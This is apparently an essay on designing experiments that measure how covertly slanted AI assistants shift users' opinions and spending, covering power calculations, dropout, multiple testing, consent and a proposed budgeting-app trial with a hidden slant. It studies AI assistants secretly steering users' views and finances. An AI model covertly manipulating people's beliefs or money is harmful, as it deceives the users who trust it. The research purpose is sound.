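Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that an experiment would detect a real effect of the expected size four times out of five. In an experiment with n people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference, in SD units, is the square root of 2/n. To be significant in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. Chance will make some estimates smaller than the true effect, and to allow for this 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For an effect of d, this gives

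n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

For d = 0.034, n is about 13,600 people per group, or more than 27,000 in all.

Velez and colleagues managed with far fewer people because they knew what participants had thought beforehand. Someone who strongly supported UBI in July will probably still support it in September, so subtracting what earlier answers predict removes much of the variation unrelated to the assistant. With 1,154 people in one group and 1,412 in the other, the standard error would have been about 0.040 without this information. The reported standard error is 0.018, which implies that the earlier answers and other background data explained roughly 79% of the variance. The required sample size shrinks in proportion to the remaining 21%, so about 2,800 people per group would be enough.

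Even by this standard, the experiment was small for the effect it measured. If the true effect is 0.034 SD, a repeat of the same size would give a statistically significant result in a two-sided test slightly less than half the time.

Spending is harder to study than opinions. Suppose, using invented figures, that an assistant changes monthly spending by $50 and that spending has an SD of $1,500 across participants. The effect is then 0.033 SD, and the formula gives about 14,000 people per group. Earlier data may help less here, because a household's spending varies more from month to month than its opinion of UBI does, with expenses such as car repairs, insurance and holidays. If earlier spending explained 30% of the variance, the trial would still need about 9,900 people per group.

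A few very large purchases can also hide the effect. In a group of 500, one person who buys a $40,000 car raises average spending that month by $80, which is more than the whole effect. Averaging over several months reduces this noise somewhat. Researchers can also cap extreme amounts, provided they choose the cap before they see the data.

An experiment needs many more participants when the slant reaches few of them, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the average effect. If the slant reaches half of the participants instead of all of them, the average effect is halved and the experiment needs four times as many people.

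### Heavy users differ from light users

Looking at the people who use an assistant most, as a way around small average effects, can mislead. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers then measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

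None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

The second result could mean that chatbots make people lonely, that lonely people turn to chatbots more often, or that a third event, such as losing a job, causes both. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned the kind of chatbot, not the amount of use, so their experiment can't separate these explanations or show that heavy use is harmless.

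The problem would be at least as bad with money. Imagine that people in debt consult an assistant 20 times a month and save $50, while people without debts consult it 5 times and save $250. Even if the assistant influenced nobody, the heavier users would save $200 less.

One remedy is to randomise how much people use the assistant, for instance by paying some participants for two conversations a week and others for ten. Another is to group people by what they did before the slant began, then compare the slanted and ordinary assistants within each group. Velez and colleagues did this using their predictions of how often UBI would come up.

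### Dropouts, guesses and repeated questions

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may stop being comparable if people drop out. Suppose support for UBI averages 3 out of 5 in both groups and the slanted assistant persuades nobody. But it annoys some firm opponents, and 5% of its group, all of whom would have answered 1, drop out. The average among those who remain is 2.95 / 0.95, or about 3.1. This false effect of 0.1 points is twice as large as the effect Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks.

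Their own experiment seems safe from bias caused by uneven dropout, since 81% of each group answered the final survey. Equal rates don't rule out this bias, because supporters might leave one group while opponents leave the other. The researchers therefore also checked whether 20 characteristics, such as party and age, predicted dropout differently in each group, and found no sign that they did. The transgender-rights experiment by Crabtree and colleagues is much harder to interpret because it lost far more of its chatbot group than of its control group. Paying people to answer the last survey, even if they have stopped using the assistant, helps reduce dropout.

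Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find. To prevent this, Jerit and colleagues used a flyer with the first free newspaper to tell people they had won the subscription in a drawing, so that they wouldn't connect it with the questionnaire that arrived later. In a study of assistants, the survey could likewise come from a separate research team and cover many topics.

The weekly questions in the UBI experiment may have kept people from changing their opinions, and could also have made them wonder why somebody was so interested in basic income. But because people answered repeatedly before the slant began, the experiment needed only about 2,600 participants instead of 27,000. A compromise would be to question a random part of the sample only at the beginning and end. If their opinions changed more than those of the people who answered weekly, the weekly questions were probably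 limiting the change.

### Choosing what to measure

Estimates of how much persuasion lasts can depend on the choice of measure, even with the same data. In one of their survey experiments, Chen, Kalla and colleagues had a chatbot argue that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. On an average of three five-point questions, the effect was 0.363 points at first and 0.206 points five weeks later, so 57% remained. When they counted only whether people supported the fee policy, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% remained. The two measures cover slightly different questions, but a study could report either as its main result.

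Testing many outcomes also makes false alarms more likely. With nine independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 37% even if the treatment does nothing. Velez and colleagues asked nine questions about the assistant and used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next smallest by eight, and so on. This raised the smallest from about 0.0054 to 0.049. Under the Holm correction, a weaker result can't have a lower corrected p-value than a stronger one, so the four clear results, on bias, persuasion, recommending the assistant and continuing to use it, all have a corrected p-value of 0.049. Without the correction, they would look much more certain.

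The assistant itself may change during a study. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, with 19,145 participants, found that the seven models it tested differed in persuasiveness, with Claude models the most persuasive. The models outperformed campaign advertisements, whereas Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in 2025 that older models only about matched them. If a company replaced its model in the fifth week of an eight-week trial, the effect might grow from then on and look like accumulation. Random assignment wouldn't help, because the update would reach both groups. Researchers can run a fixed version on their own platform, as Velez and colleagues did, or start participants in different weeks so that an update reaches them at different points in their use.

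Bank records avoid the faulty memories and good intentions that distort people's own reports of their spending, but they can be incomplete. Suppose someone moves $200 into savings and puts $200 of groceries on a credit card from another bank. If the researchers see only the first bank's records, spending appears to have fallen and saving to have risen, even though the new debt cancels out the added savings. A trial would therefore need access to all of a participant's accounts, including cards and loans, and would have to exclude transfers between them. Records also can't show why somebody bought something, so a short questionnaire about large purchases would still be useful.

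### Consent to a hidden treatment

People can't fully consent to a slant that a study has to hide from them. Jerit and colleagues note that researchers usually ask for consent in laboratories but often not in field experiments. Skipping consent may be acceptable when the treatment is a free newspaper, but it is harder to defend when the treatment is an assistant that people trust with private questions and that is secretly slanted against their views.

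Velez and colleagues used a consent form that mentioned persuasive information but not its subject. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt from full review. Software alerted the researchers to conversations that seemed unsafe, and in their earlier experiment on social media, they instructed the assistant to drop its arguments if a user showed distress. They do not report telling participants afterwards which side the assistant had taken.

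Like other warnings, a general consent form of this kind may weaken the effect. Both groups read the same form, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the result applies to people who have had some warning.

Telling participants afterwards that the assistant was slanted, known as debriefing, makes it hard to measure how long a shift lasts, because a later survey would measure the combined effect of the slant and the explanation. One solution would be to debrief a random half of participants immediately and the rest a month later, just after a second survey. That survey would show how much of the shift remains and whether the explanation removes it, though half the participants would wait a month to be told. The delay would be reasonable for a mild slant toward saving, but not for one that made people hostile to refugees.

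*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) raises two further risks. People who resist an argument may end up believing the opposite more strongly, and large collections of transcripts can expose private information. The privacy risk is greater if researchers also hold bank records. They could reduce it by having software count how often the slant appeared in the transcripts and storing only those counts with the financial data.

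### A trial of spending, saving and views of foreigners

A single trial could measure all three outcomes if researchers worked with a budgeting app whose users have already linked their accounts. The app would have an assistant for everyday questions, and the researchers would randomly assign each participant twice. The first assignment would decide whether the assistant leaned toward saving or spending. The second would decide whether it wrote about immigrants as usual or added accurate, sympathetic context whenever they came up. Because the two assignments are independent, every participant would count in both comparisons.

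The trial could be much smaller if it compared an assistant slanted toward saving with one slanted toward spending, and had no neutral group. If each slant changed monthly spending by $50, the gap between the groups would be $100, or 0.067 SD. With three main outcomes, a simple correction for multiple tests lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 1.7%, which replaces 1.96 in the formula with 2.39. The trial would then need about 4,700 people in each group, or 9,400 in all, without adjusting for earlier records. It would need four times as many if each slant changed spending by only $25. A trial of 9,400 could also detect a shift of 0.03 SD in views of immigrants, if baseline answers predicted those views as well as they predicted views of UBI. But without a neutral group, researchers couldn't tell whether a $100 gap came from one group saving more or the other spending more.

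The assistant would run for three months on a fixed model. Half of the participants would use a slanted version throughout, while the rest would use an ordinary one for two months and the slanted one only in the third. Unlike in Kirk and colleagues' study of beliefs about AI consciousness, everyone would have had a recent conversation before the final measurements. A larger effect among those who used the slanted version for all three months would therefore suggest that shifts accumulate. This part of the trial would be the least certain because it depends on a difference between two small effects.

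The researchers would define the outcomes before starting:

- Spending would be all money leaving the linked accounts, apart from transfers, investments and debt repayments.
- Saving would be the change in cash and investments minus debts, ignoring movements in share prices.
- Views of immigrants would come from questions on warmth, perceived threat and policy, asked at the beginning and end among questions on other subjects.

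Participants could also divide a small bonus between a charity for refugees and another local charity, which would test whether any new sympathy affects how they give money. The app would log how often each slant appeared, so that the researchers could estimate its effect on the participants who encountered it as well as on all participants.

To protect participants, the researchers would exclude anyone with overdue debts and limit the spending slant to choices on which reasonable advisers disagree, such as whether to replace an old mattress. An independent committee would monitor the records and stop the trial if overdrafts rose in one group. The immigration slant would always be sympathetic, so the researchers couldn't learn how well a hostile one would work.

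Paying 9,400 people for three months at Velez and colleagues' rate of $4 a week would cost about half a million dollars. Recruitment could be the bigger obstacle. If emails to voters produced active participants at the same rate as in the UBI experiment, this trial would need to send about 15 million emails. Recruiting through a budgeting app would avoid that, but people who track their budgets are probably more careful with money than most, and may be harder to persuade to buy something like a mattress.
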